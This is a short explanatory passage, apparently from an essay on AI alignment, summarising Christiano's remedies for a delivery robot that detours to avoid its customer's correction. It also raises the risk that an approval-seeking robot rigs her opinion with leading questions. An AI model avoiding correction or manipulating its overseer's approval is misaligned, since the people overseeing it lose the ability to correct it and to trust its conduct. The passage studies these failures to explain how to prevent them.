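Christiano suggests two remedies for the robot that avoids its customer. He finds one of them, Dewey's approach, intuitively more attractive but more complicated when the robot can't compute the posterior.

The other remedy is for the robot to learn what people want it to do while it is still learning. If someone asked the customer whether the robot should take a detour to avoid correction, the customer would obviously say no. The robot can learn this preference the same way it learns where to deliver. It doesn't need to calculate how valuable a question is under its current goal, because the customer's view of when it should ask already takes that into account. Christiano calls this approach more ad hoc but much easier to adapt to a robot with limited memory and computing power.

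Ana could tell her robot to ask plain questions and never to stay away from her to avoid hearing an answer. But the robot can also influence her opinion of how it behaves, and *Reward function learning* classes most agents that act on people's approval as riggable. Giving these instructions before the robot has any coffee to deliver would help, because it can't change what she has already said. The robot would still have to judge whether a question like "You don't mind a few wheel marks, do you?" counts as plain.
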